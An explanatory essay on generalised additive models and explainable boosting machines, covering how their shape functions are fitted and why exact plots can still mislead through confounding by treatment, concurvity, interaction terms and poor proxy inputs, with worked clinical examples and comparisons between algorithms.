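# Do Additive Shape-Function Models Give Faithful Interpretability or Only Readable Plots?

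## How additive models work and what is claimed for them

A generalised additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one from each input. A hospital model might take a patient's age, breathing rate and a blood test, read a number off a curve for each, and add the numbers to get a risk score. Each curve, called a shape function, can bend, dip or jump, but it depends on only one input, so anyone can plot it, and the plots for all the inputs show the whole model. The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced GAMs in the 1980s. GAMs have since attracted people who build models for medicine and credit, where the usual alternatives (deep neural networks, large collections of decision trees) often predict somewhat better but are nearly impossible to read.

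The main appeal of additive models is safety. If the whole model fits on a few pages of plots, perhaps a doctor or loan officer can look through them and catch a harmful pattern before the model is used.

### The formula and a worked prediction

A linear model gives each input a single slope. A GAM replaces the slope with a function:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here y is the outcome, E[y] its expected value for a given set of inputs, b a constant called the intercept, and each f a shape function. The link function g puts the outcome on a scale where adding makes sense. For a house price, g can leave the value unchanged. For a yes/no outcome, E[y] is a probability p, which must stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of shape functions can take any value. The usual link in that case is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. A score s on this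 scale converts back to a probability of 1/(1+e^(−s)), so a score of zero means 50%.

The model also needs a rule to fix the height of each curve, because raising one curve by 1 everywhere and lowering another by 1 changes no prediction. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) describe the standard fix, called centring, in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, a paper on predicting sideways ground movement in earthquakes. Centring shifts each curve until its average over the training data is zero and moves the shifts into the intercept. The intercept then equals the model's average score, and a positive value on a curve means that the feature pushes the score above average.

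Take a pneumonia patient. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, worked with 14,199 such patients, of whom 10.86% died. The log-odds of 10.86% is about −2.10, which will do as an intercept (the true average score would differ somewhat). Their age curve runs from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about +0.35 for those of 85 and over. Treat those values as log-odds, and suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient's fast breathing reads +0.20 on its curve and a raised blood urea level +0.30. For a patient aged 87:

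−2.10 + 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.30 = −1.25, a probability of death of about 22%.

If the same patient were 45 years old, the age term would be −0.25, the score −1.85 and the probability of death about 14%. The change in age moves the score by 0.60, which multiplies the odds of death by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

That factor of 1.8 is the same for every patient, but the change in probability depends on the patient's other readings. Someone whose other readings are reassuring might go from a score of −4.0 at 45 to −3.4 at 87, which raises the risk of death only from 1.8% to 3.2%. The common remark that each input's effect in a GAM does not depend on the other inputs is therefore true of the score but not of the probability that most readers care about.

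### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The formula does not specify how to obtain the curves. Most of the recent claims concern the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM in which each curve is the sum of many tiny decision trees. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes the open-source package with which the team released the EBM at Microsoft.

At the start of training, the software divides the range of each numerical input into up to 1,024 bins, which by default hold roughly equal numbers of cases. Each category of a non-numerical input gets its own bin, and missing values get one too. The model then uses only the bin a value falls in, so the finished curve is a series of steps. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, write it as a sum over bins, with one learned score per bin.

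Next the model predicts the same thing for everybody, the log-odds of the outcome in the training data. This is wrong for nearly every patient, and the errors are called residuals. The algorithm takes the first input, say age, and fits a very small tree to the residuals using only age. With two leaves, the current default according to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page, the tree makes a single cut, for example lowering the score below age 67 and raising it above. The algorithm multiplies this adjustment by a learning rate (0.015 for yes/no outcomes), adds it to the age curve, recomputes the residuals, and goes on to the next input. After the last input it returns to the first, and it continues for hundreds or thousands of rounds, until predictions on held-out data stop improving. Because each tree uses only one input, all the age trees add up to one age curve.

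The low learning rate matters because inputs overlap. If two inputs are exact copies and each step can fit whatever signal remains, then with learning rate η the copy that goes first ends up with a share 1/(2−η) of the effect and the other with (1−η)/(2−η). At η = 1 the first copy gets the whole effect. At η = 0.015 the split is 50.4% to 49.6%, so the order of the inputs hardly matters, as Nori and colleagues intend. But the even split comes from the algorithm, since a split of 100 to 0 would fit the same data equally well.

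The software also repeats the whole procedure on different subsets of the data, 14 times by default, and averages the resulting curves, a technique called bagging. Averaging makes the curves more stable, and the software uses the spread among the 14 versions to draw the error bars on the plots.

Some effects depend on two inputs together, and no sum of one-input curves can represent them. In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012), the best GAM misclassified 17.2% of cases on a task of telling the letters A to M from the rest of the alphabet, while a random forest, which averages many full-sized trees, misclassified 6.2%. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) therefore added a limited number of interaction terms, functions of two inputs that a heat map can display. In the version that Caruana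 (2020) sketches in a class tutorial, the algorithm freezes the one-input curves, computes the residuals, which are what the curves leave unexplained, and ranks all possible pairs of inputs against them. The ranking method is deliberately crude. For each pair, it tries one cut on each input, which divides the plane into four boxes, predicts the average residual in each box, and records how much error the best cuts remove. The top pairs are then fitted in the same slow rotation as the single inputs.

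Correlated inputs can distort the ranking of pairs. If x₂ and x₃ interact and x₁ closely tracks x₃, then x₁ and x₂ may look like an interacting pair and enter the model first. Lou and colleagues expected that refitting the entire model after adding each pair would shrink the false pair's effect, but refitting is slow on large datasets, so they relaxed that requirement.

The textbook description, in which training simply rotates through the inputs, is also slightly out of date. Since version 0.5.1, released in February 2024, InterpretML has by default mixed in "greedy" steps, which work on whichever input is expected to give the largest gain. By default, these outnumber the rotating steps ten to one. The same release turned on smoothing by default. InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs* explains that the trees cut at random places in the opening rounds, which creates a smooth base before the search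 for the best cuts begins. The reference page for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* warns that both changes can improve accuracy but may alter the learned graphs. Two analysts using the same data but different versions of the package could therefore get different plots.

### Why trees keep jumps that splines smooth away

Before EBMs, most people fitted GAMs with splines, smooth curves made by joining polynomial pieces. To stop a spline from chasing noise, the fitting procedure adds a penalty for wiggliness to the prediction error:

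error + λ × Σ ∫ fⱼ″(x)² dx

The second derivative f″ measures how sharply the curve bends, and λ sets how heavily bending is penalized. With a very large λ, each curve becomes a straight line. The penalty is especially large for sudden steps. A rise of height h over a width w has a penalty of roughly h²/w³, so halving the width multiplies the penalty by eight, and a true jump would make it infinite. The spline therefore has to turn a jump into a ramp, whereas a tree can make a jump with a single cut.

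Whether that is an advantage depends on whether the jumps are real. Lou and colleagues point out that many are. Water freezes at a particular temperature, and people who decide on loans, school admissions or medical procedures often apply fixed cut-offs. In their 2012 comparison, bagged and boosted small trees had about 5% less error than splines on average. The typical error fell from 5.67 to 4.89 on a concrete-strength dataset, and the error rate fell from 6.4% to 4.8% on spam detection. Splines were a little better on a music dataset. Boosted trees with 16 leaves and no bagging fitted noise and did far worse than splines on the regression tasks. Lou and colleagues also remark that the smoother spline plots may look more appealing and easier to interpret even where they fit worse.

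Neural additive models are a third way to get the curves. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, give each input its own small neural network, train all the networks together, and add their outputs. They found that ordinary networks, like splines, tend to smooth over jumps. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to memorise a toy dataset with a random probability at each of 100 points, and it produced a fairly smooth line through the middle. To capture the jumps, they had to design a unit whose output can change steeply in response to a tiny change in input. On intensive-care data, though, the jumpy and smooth versions scored about the same, so accuracy alone could not show which curves to believe.

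The neural version and the EBM have similar accuracy, but unrestricted models are sometimes clearly more accurate than both. On California house prices, Agarwal and colleagues report an error of 0.557 for EBMs and 0.562 for their own method, against 0.492 for an ordinary deep network. The gap between additive and unrestricted models is much smaller on several medical and credit datasets. Additive models seem to be usually competitive on tables of meaningful inputs, with a loss of accuracy that varies by dataset.

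### The claim as a chain of premises

A black box is a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow. Methods that explain one after training build a second, simpler account of it, and Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that this account can misdescribe the original. A GAM needs no second account because its plotted curves are the functions it uses to compute predictions. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, use this difference to separate interpretable models from merely explained ones.

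Much larger claims rest on this difference. InterpretML's documentation page *Explainable Boosting Machine* calls EBMs "completely interpretable", and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) repeats the phrase. Caruana and colleagues also claim a practical benefit. They report that their pneumonia model had learned dangerous patterns, including that asthma lowers the risk of death, and that the model's form allowed these patterns "to be recognized and removed". Inspection can protect people in this way only if five things are true.

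1. The curves are the model. What the plots display is what the software computes.
2. The curves are the only ones that fit. No other set predicts about as well while showing a different pattern.
3. A reader can understand them, in the sense of stating correctly what a plot shows.
4. A reader recognises the harmful ones, and does not raise the alarm over every harmless one as well.
5. The repair removes the harm, when somebody deletes or redraws a bad curve.

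Any one of the five premises can fail while the others hold. All five also apply to newer proposals to inspect neural networks through learned curves. Some of these proposals use Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which put a curve on every connection, and others use sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's internal activity from a few active units at a time.

A toy model in InterpretML's *EBM Internals* shows how much the first two premises can differ. Its three training cases each pair a country and a number with an outcome: Peru and 7 with 450, Fiji and 8 with 550, and Peru and 9 with 350. The trained EBM has an intercept of 450 and two lookup tables. In the country table, Fiji adds 84.55 and Peru subtracts 42.28. In the number table, 7 adds 42.28, 8 adds 15.45 and 9 subtracts 57.72. The prediction for the Fiji case is 450 + 84.55 + 15.45 = 550, which is correct, and the documentation notes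 that the stored values are identical to the plotted ones, so the first premise holds exactly.

The three predictions stay the same if both countries contribute zero and the numbers 7, 8 and 9 contribute 0, +100 and −100. Both versions obey the centring rule, which fixes only the constants. The country has a large effect in the first version's plots and none in the second's. For Fiji with the number 7, a combination absent from the data, the two models predict 577 and 450. The predictions differ because Fiji appears only with 8, so adding a million cases with the same overlap to these three would not remove the difference.

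A model can have too many plots for a reader to understand it. Caruana and colleagues used 46 inputs and chose 10 interaction terms by cross-validation, for a total of 56 plots. The current default for yes/no outcomes is three interaction terms per input, so the same data would give 46 curves and 138 heat maps. InterpretML's guidance is to choose the number with interpretability in mind. The shape of a curve doesn't show that it results from past treatment or from how a clinic keeps its records, so a reader who doesn't already know this could describe every plot correctly and still miss the harmful one.

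These gaps tend to get little attention in published arguments. Agarwal and colleagues correctly state that their plots are an "exact description" of how the model computes a prediction, then conclude in the next sentence that a decision-maker can easily interpret the model and understand exactly how it makes decisions. To support that conclusion on the intensive-care data, they checked the model's behaviour with one doctor. Rudin and colleagues make the more careful claim that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and may well lead them to distrust it.

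Overlapping inputs can also undermine repairs to the model. Suppose an analyst requires one curve to rise steadily to match medical knowledge. InterpretML recommends against imposing such a rule during training, since the algorithm may compensate through a correlated input and hide the violation. The constrained curve would then look right, but part of the old pattern would remain in another curve.

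## Three meanings of "faithful": to the model, to the data, to causes

Writers who recommend GAMs often call the plots faithful, and they can mean three different things by it.

- *Faithful to the model*: the display gives exactly what the model computes. At every value x of an input, the height of the plotted curve is the number f(x) that the software adds to the score.
- *Faithful to the data*: the displayed pattern is a stable association in the population and does not come from the fitting method. A fresh sample from the same population, or another sensible way of fitting the curves, would give nearly the same plot.
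- *Faithful to causes*: the displayed pattern shows what would happen if somebody changed the input, or the treatment tied to it. If the curve is 0.5 lower at one value than at another, moving a patient from the higher point to the lower one would cut the log-odds of death by 0.5.

A GAM guarantees only that its plots are faithful to the model. Anyone can check this without patient data by comparing the plots with the software's stored scores. An analyst needs new data, or at least several refits, to check whether a plot is faithful to the data. Checking whether it is faithful to causes requires an experiment or causal knowledge from outside the dataset.

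### A constructed example

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with a lung infection, and 200 of them also have condition A. Doctors know that A is dangerous, so they send every patient with A to intensive care, and 5% of these patients die. The other 800 get ordinary care, and 10% of them die. If the patients with A also got ordinary care, 20% of them would die. These numbers are made up, but the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues shows this kind of pattern for asthma.

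| Group | Chance of death | Log-odds | Gap to the other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients, ordinary care | 10% | −2.197 | 0 |
| Patients with A, intensive care (what the records show) | 5% | −2.944 | −0.75 |
| Patients with A, ordinary care (what would happen) | 20% | −1.386 | +0.81 |

A GAM trained on the hospital's records with A as its only input gives patients with A a score 0.75 lower than other patients. (Centring would change the scores to −0.60 for patients with A and +0.15 for the others, but the gap stays the same.) The plot shows exactly what the software computes. The association is also real. As long as the hospital keeps treating patients the same way, patients with A will keep dying half as often as the others, and more data will only make the estimate more precise. But the term has the wrong sign as a guide to how dangerous A is without special care.

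Suppose the hospital uses the model to decide who gets its 200 intensive-care places. The patients with A have the lowest predicted risk, so they lose their places, and 40 of them die instead of 10. The places go to 200 of the other patients, 20 of whom would have died under ordinary care. Even if intensive care saved all 20, there would be 10 more deaths overall.

No analyst could estimate the +0.81 from these records, because every patient with A received intensive care. If A were harmless and intensive care useless, so that 5% of these patients would die with or without it, the records and the plot would be the same.

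*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) sets out three conditions needed to estimate what would happen without treatment. The records must include whatever influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome (exchangeability). A patient's untreated risk must be the same in a world without the treatment as in this one (consistency). Some patients of every kind must go untreated (positivity), but in this hospital patients with A are always treated. Randomised trials satisfy exchangeability because chance assigns the treatment, but *From algorithms to action* cautions that single trials are generally too small to model many patient characteristics.

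A curve can also misstate an effect when nobody has treated patients selectively. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, and a GAM takes both the drug and the patient's later blood pressure as inputs. The drug adds no information beyond the blood pressure, so with enough data its curve would be flat, and a reader could conclude that the drug does nothing. Zapata Gonzalez (2026) points out in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* that it is invalid to change one input while holding fixed another that it affects. Zapata Gonzalez proposes drawing a graph of what causes what, fitting a separate GAM for each variable from its direct causes, and passing any change through these models in causal order. The graph has to come from expert knowledge or a causal-discovery algorithm, and Zapata Gonzalez concedes that in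 practice nobody can confirm that it is exactly right.

### Whether a term is harmful depends on its use

For some purposes, −0.75 is the right number. Suppose an insurer pays $50,000 for each death and wants to budget for next year's patients, whom the hospital will treat as before. The model predicts 10 deaths among 200 patients with A, which would cost the insurer $500,000. If someone had "corrected" the term to +0.81, the model would predict 40 deaths and a cost of $2 million, four times the right amount. So calling the term harmful or spurious makes little sense without saying what the model is for.

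Van Geloven and colleagues distinguish four risks that a clinical model could predict when some patients start a treatment later on. If intensive care in the constructed example always begins before anybody dies, the four risks for patients with A could hardly be further apart:

| What the model predicts | Patients with A | Other patients | A use that it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, whatever care follows | 5% | 10% | Forecasts while care stays the same |
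| Death or intensive care | 100% | 10% | Counting bad outcomes, where needing the treatment is itself one |
| Death before intensive care starts | 0% | 10% | Judging the danger of a waiting list |
| Death if nobody got intensive care | 20% | 10% | Informing the decision to start intensive care |

A GAM could learn any of these four risks and plot it exactly. Van Geloven and colleagues conclude that only the risk without treatment can inform the decision to start treatment. The other three depend on the existing pattern of treatment, and acting on them changes that pattern.

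People can make this mistake with QRISK3, a calculator for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Its developers used data on people who were not taking statins at the start, but ignored statins that people began later. Anyone who reads its output as the risk without statins will underestimate that risk and may leave patients untreated. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) point out in *Treatment Drop-in* that offering treatment to people at high predicted risk implicitly assumes this reading.

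In the constructed example, a hospital that monitored the model's accuracy would notice the harm, but only after people had died: the model predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with A, and 20% would now be dying. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which monitoring would be falsely reassuring. A cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients, and keeps it for those whom a model predicts will live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit most. They die sooner, the survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model's predictions distinguish short survivors from long ones more accurately. In the same setting, a model whose predicted risks match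 the observed death rates both before and after it starts guiding treatment cannot have changed any outcomes, so it was useless for the decision.

Whether an explanation should be faithful to the model or to the data also depends on its use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, study Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the model's inputs. Interventional Shapley values break the correlations between inputs, so an input that the model ignores gets no credit. Observational Shapley values keep those correlations, so an ignored input can get credit if it is correlated with one the model uses. The interventional version worked far better for helping loan applicants lower their predicted risk of default. But in a simulation where a drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational version recovered more of the 40, making it better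 for choosing which genes to test in the laboratory.

For a GAM without interaction terms, an input's interventional Shapley value is the height of its centred curve. The plots therefore give the kind of explanation that suits the loan applicant. But the word "interventional" is misleading, because the intervention changes a number that goes into the software, not the applicant's finances.

### Rudin's case and the sceptical replies

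*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), the best-known case for inherently interpretable models, argues that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten. Even when its predictions match the model's, it may use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation could use race even if COMPAS does not.

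Rudin's argument is explicitly about faithfulness to the model. The paper uses "explanation" to mean an account of how the model works, and makes no claim about the world outside it. The practical benefits come from people who add what they know. For instance, the COMPAS score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge could see this omission at once if the model were transparent. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, correcting the data and discovering false assumptions about how the data had arisen.

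The law sometimes requires faithfulness to the model. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, and Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) say in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* that these must reveal the reasoning the model actually uses. Their own definition of faithfulness is looser than this suggests, because they also want lenders to be able to keep their models secret. If a rule rejects everyone with an income below $5,000, the lender may tell a 20-year-old that the reason was an income below $5,000 and an age of 20 or less. Zhong and colleagues defend this by arguing that the lender could have split the rule by age without changing any decision. But an applicant who reapplied at 21 with the same income would still be refused.

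*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) observes that people ask for interpretability when test accuracy misses something they care about, such as causes, fairness or safety in a new setting. A transparent model need not provide any of these. In Lipton's example, a linear model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Either way, the weights would show exactly what the model computes. Lipton therefore wants anyone who claims interpretability to define it. GAMs also fit Lipton's description of linear models in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), as interpretable in the sense of being simple but "decidedly not" in the sense of explaining what the model depends on in the world.

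According to *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), a scientist can draw conclusions about the world from a model's parts only if each part represents some part of the phenomenon. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) object to papers that present shape functions as descriptions of the real world. They doubt that the plots are faithful to the data, let alone to causes, because different sets of curves can predict about equally well.

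Rudin and Lipton contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Rudin is right that a GAM's plots are faithful to the model, and Lipton is right that this does not make them faithful to causes. The remaining dispute is over how often a reader of an exact plot will supply the missing causal knowledge. The grid project shows that this can happen, but one success by an expert team is weak evidence of the usual rate. There is some evidence that researchers instead read causes into predictive results. *Prediction or causality?*, a review of observational medical studies, found that researchers in 14 of 47 prediction studies (30%) interpreted their predictors causally, often by suggesting that patients change them to improve their prognosis.

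Other writers question whether exactness matters so much. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the ethicist Alex John London (2019) argues against the strict standard that a medical system, or the expert who relies on it, must ground its advice in knowledge of causal relationships. He argues that verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation because medicine's own causal knowledge is often incomplete. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers opacity a problem insofar as it keeps a model from generalising or hampers joint decisions by clinicians and machines. By that standard, an exact plot is worth having only if it helps with generalisation or joint decisions.

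### An exact plot of a poor input

So far, every input has been what its label says. This is not true of heart rate in the pneumonia records that Chen and colleagues used to study missing values. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, and the dataset recorded it as zero. Clinicians often don't record readings they consider normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The EBM's curve is at −0.04 for a heart rate of zero and at a constant +0.22 from 38 to 125. Read literally, the curve would mean that a patient whose heart has stopped is at lower risk than one with a healthy pulse of 70.

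The plot is faithful to the model throughout. At zero it is also faithful to the data, since patients without a recorded rate do have a lower risk. No patients have rates between 38 and 125, so the height of the curve there depends only on how the software fills the gap. Chen and colleagues note that this is harmless if normal rates are always entered as zeros. But if the hospital connects a monitor that records a normal rate of 70, the patient's score rises by 0.26, which raises the predicted odds of death by about 30%.

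Labels can mislead in language models too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) considers an internal variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The variable's numerical effect on the output can be exactly right even though the label is incomplete. The paper calls this numerical accuracy "causal faithfulness", but it amounts to faithfulness to the model, because the effect is on the model's output.

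A proxy can fail even when its label is accurate. Lipton notes that the credit-scoring company FICO uses a person's debt ratio, which people can improve by asking for higher credit limits. Someone who owes $3,000 against limits of $6,000 has a ratio of 50%. If the bank raises the limits to $10,000, the ratio falls to 30% and the score improves, though the person is no better able to repay. A plot of the debt ratio would show the applicant how to gain points. It might also reflect a real association among past borrowers, at least until enough people used the trick to weaken it.

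## When equally accurate models draw different curves

Suppose a hospital's records contain the same blood test result, x, in two columns, x₁ and x₂. A plain model uses the curves f₁ = x and f₂ = 0. A cancelling model uses f₁ = 2x and f₂ = −x. Both give every patient a risk score of x, so they are equally accurate by any measure. But the cancelling model's falling curve makes a high reading look protective, and an analyst who deleted that curve as absurd would leave a model with twice the correct slope.

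The curves (1+c)x and −cx add up to x for any number c, so infinitely many models fit equally well. As in the toy model with Peru and Fiji, neither centring nor more data of the same kind narrows the choice. If the hospital later stops filling in the x₂ column and the software enters zeros, the plain model still gives a score of x, while the cancelling model gives 2x.

Medical records contain many near-copies, which are harder to deal with than exact copies that an analyst can easily find and drop. Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues (2023) worked with 363,398 patients and 1,590 inputs in *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction*. Their examples of overlap include height, weight and body mass index, and the average and latest values of the same laboratory test.

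### Concurvity and the penalty against it

The general problem is called concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) defines it roughly as a set of curves, not all of them flat, adding up to a constant for every case in the data. Adding a multiple of those curves to a fitted GAM changes the plots without changing the predictions for those cases. For the duplicated blood test, the curves are x and −x.

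A table of correlations can miss concurvity. In one published example, x₁ follows a bell curve around zero and x₂ is its absolute value, |x₁|. Their correlation is zero, yet a V-shaped curve on x₁ reproduces x₂ exactly. If the outcome equals x₂, a GAM can fit it equally well with a straight line on x₂, a V on x₁, or a mix of the two.

When the overlap is strong but imperfect, the data favour one set of curves only weakly, though a larger sample helps. In a linear model with two inputs whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimated slope is 1/(1−ρ²) times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs, which is about 5 times at ρ = 0.9 and 50 times at ρ = 0.99.

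Siems and colleagues propose a penalty for neural additive models and others trained in the same way. Training minimises

error + λ × average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs of inputs,

where λ sets how strongly the penalty discourages correlated contributions. On California house prices, they trained 60 models with the penalty and 60 without, each from a different random start. Without it, the curves for the number of households and for population largely cancelled each other out. With it, both curves became nearly flat, and the contributions of the inputs varied less from one start to the next. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other inputs, hardly changed. The penalty increased the prediction error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64.

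The penalty makes the plots tidier, but it can't supply information that the data lack. When Siems and colleagues gave a model two identical inputs, the penalised version relied on one or the other depending on the random start. Zhang and colleagues object that such a choice is arbitrary, and they give a less obvious case. They simulated an outcome that depends directly on an input x₅, which is the square of another input x₃ plus a little noise. A model with x₅ had an error of 0.528, and a model with x₃ in its place had an error of 0.539. Noise alone accounts for 0.5 of each. An analyst with only the x₃ model would see a convincing curve for an input that has no direct effect on the outcome.

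The penalty can also make a model's estimates of each feature's contribution less accurate. If age and blood pressure both raise a patient's risk and tend to rise together, their true contributions are correlated, but the penalty pushes the model to reduce that correlation.

Van Ness and colleagues instead reduced the overlap before training with ControlBurn, a method that selects a small set of inputs. Their EBM reached an AUC of 0.834 with 50 inputs chosen by ControlBurn, and the same AUC with 50 chosen by another method, the lasso. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Theirs is a version that takes time into account.) ControlBurn dropped gender and race, and Van Ness and colleagues suggest that these may carry little signal once a model has the other clinical inputs. An equally possible explanation is that the other inputs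 carry the same signal.

### Moving an effect between curves and heat maps

Interaction terms add another kind of freedom, even when the inputs are independent. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are 1 for patients who take two particular drugs and 0 for those who don't, and only the combination is dangerous, adding 1 to the score. A model can represent this with two flat curves and a heat map of x₁x₂, in which one of the four cells is hot. But

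x₁x₂ = 1/4 + (x₁ − ½)/2 + (x₂ − ½)/2 + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½),

so the model could instead have two rising curves and a chequered heat map, with +1/4 for patients who take both drugs or neither and −1/4 for those who take one. Every prediction stays the same. A reader of the flat curves would conclude that neither drug matters alone, and a reader of the rising ones that each drug adds half a point.

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule for choosing between such versions. An interaction term should contain only what the single-input curves cannot express, which means that every row and every column of the heat map must average zero. A procedure called purification enforces this. It subtracts each row's average from the row and adds it to the curve for the input that the rows represent, then does the same with the columns,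 and repeats until there are no averages left to move. Finally, it moves the averages of the curves into the intercept.

For the two drugs, the heat map starts with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The row averages are 0 and ½, and subtracting them leaves (0, 0) and (−½, ½). The column averages are now −¼ and ¼, and subtracting those leaves (¼, −¼) and (−¼, ¼), the chequered pattern in the formula. If either drug alone added the full point, purification would give the same rising curves and the same pattern with its signs reversed. The interactions in the two cases are equally strong, even though they sound like different kinds.

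The averages in this example treat all four combinations of drugs as equally common. Suppose instead that a share p of patients takes each drug, independently of the other. The purified form is then

x₁x₂ = p² + p(x₁ − p) + p(x₂ − p) + (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p).

The curve for each drug now rises by p, the share of patients who take that drug. The rise is 0.1 in a hospital where 10% of patients take each drug and 0.9 in one where 90% do, though both hospitals run the same model and get the same predictions. A purified curve is an average over a particular population, so a reader needs to know which population was used.

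This matters in practice because nobody knows the exact distribution of the inputs. Lengerich and colleagues tried treating all combinations of inputs as equally common, using the observed frequencies, and blending the two. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the choice hardly affected the age curve when training fitted single-input curves before interactions, as it does in EBMs. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, which has many interactions, changed noticeably. On California house prices, a boosted-tree model's heat map of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, an error that purification removed.

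Van Ness and colleagues describe purification as part of EBM training and say it makes each curve show the "full and sole effects" of its input. That claim is too strong if inputs overlap, because purification only picks one way of writing a given function. The plain and cancelling models of the duplicated blood test are different functions, x₁ and 2x₁ − x₂, which agree only where x₁ equals x₂. Neither has an interaction to purify, so purification would leave both unchanged.

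### Nine algorithms on the same data

How much do the curves differ on real data? Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared nine ways of fitting them:

- the standard EBM of the time, which rotated through the inputs, and a "best-first" version that always worked on the input offering the largest gain;
- two GAMs built with XGBoost, a popular package for boosted trees, one of which spread its trees more evenly over the inputs;
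- splines;
- FLAM, which penalises differences between neighbouring values and so produces flat stretches with occasional jumps;
- ordinary logistic regression and two crude variants that put the inputs into bins.

Each model was trained five times, on different splits, for each of ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. The datasets had between 457 and 284,807 cases. The EBM, the standard XGBoost model, the splines and FLAM had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of one another.

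Models with nearly equal accuracy can still draw conflicting plots. On records of reoffending in Broward County, Florida, the best-first EBM showed almost no effect of race, while the spline model showed a strong one. FLAM showed no effect of the length of a defendant's stay, but in the spline model the predicted risk rose steeply with it. The three models had AUCs of 74.5%, 74.3% and 74.2%, which differ by less than a single algorithm's results on different splits of the data. An auditor looking for racial bias could clear the EBM and flag the spline model, and their accuracy would give no reason to prefer either conclusion.

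Part of the difference comes from how many inputs an algorithm uses. Chang and colleagues measured this by reducing a model to its intercept and adding the curves back one at a time, most useful first. The resulting "feature density" is close to 0 when a few inputs account for nearly all the drop in error, and close to 50 when every input contributes equally. The best-first EBM had the lowest average density, 16.2, compared with 20.4 for the standard EBM.

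Sparse models can obscure a pattern by moving it into correlated inputs, and they can leave out an input that matters only to a small group. On the Florida data, the sparse best-first EBM's loss, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, was 0.5% higher than the standard EBM's overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. That group had only 31 people, however, and the sparse model did better for the 11 Native American defendants. Census income data provide firmer evidence. The sparse model's loss on those data was 5.3% higher overall, 7.1% higher for the 311 people in the American Indian and Eskimo group, and 19% higher for the 271 classed as "other". Removing race from the standard EBM raised its loss by 0.15% overall and by 5.6% for the American Indian and Eskimo group.

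InterpretML has since moved its defaults towards the best-first approach by using greedy steps. Chang and colleagues tested only the two extremes, so their results for the standard EBM may not apply to a model trained with today's settings.

To test which algorithms draw the right curves, the researchers kept the real inputs from six datasets and replaced the outcomes with ones generated by a known GAM. They did this with five kinds of GAM, which made thirty datasets. They measured the distance between the fitted and true curves, scaled it so that the best algorithm on each dataset scored 100 and the worst 0, and recorded each algorithm's worst score across the five kinds of generating GAM. Every algorithm had an advantage on data generated by its own kind of GAM. Splines recovered smooth curves well and did poorly on FLAM's steps, and the reverse held for FLAM.

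| Algorithm | Average AUC (%) | Feature density (%) | Worst-case match to the true curves | Sum of six ranks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 86.6 | 20.4 | 38.1 | 12.5 |
| XGBoost | 86.6 | 18.8 | 52.2 | 13 |
| FLAM | 86.4 | 17.2 | 53.8 | 17 |
| Splines | 86.5 | 19.3 | 35.1 | 22 |
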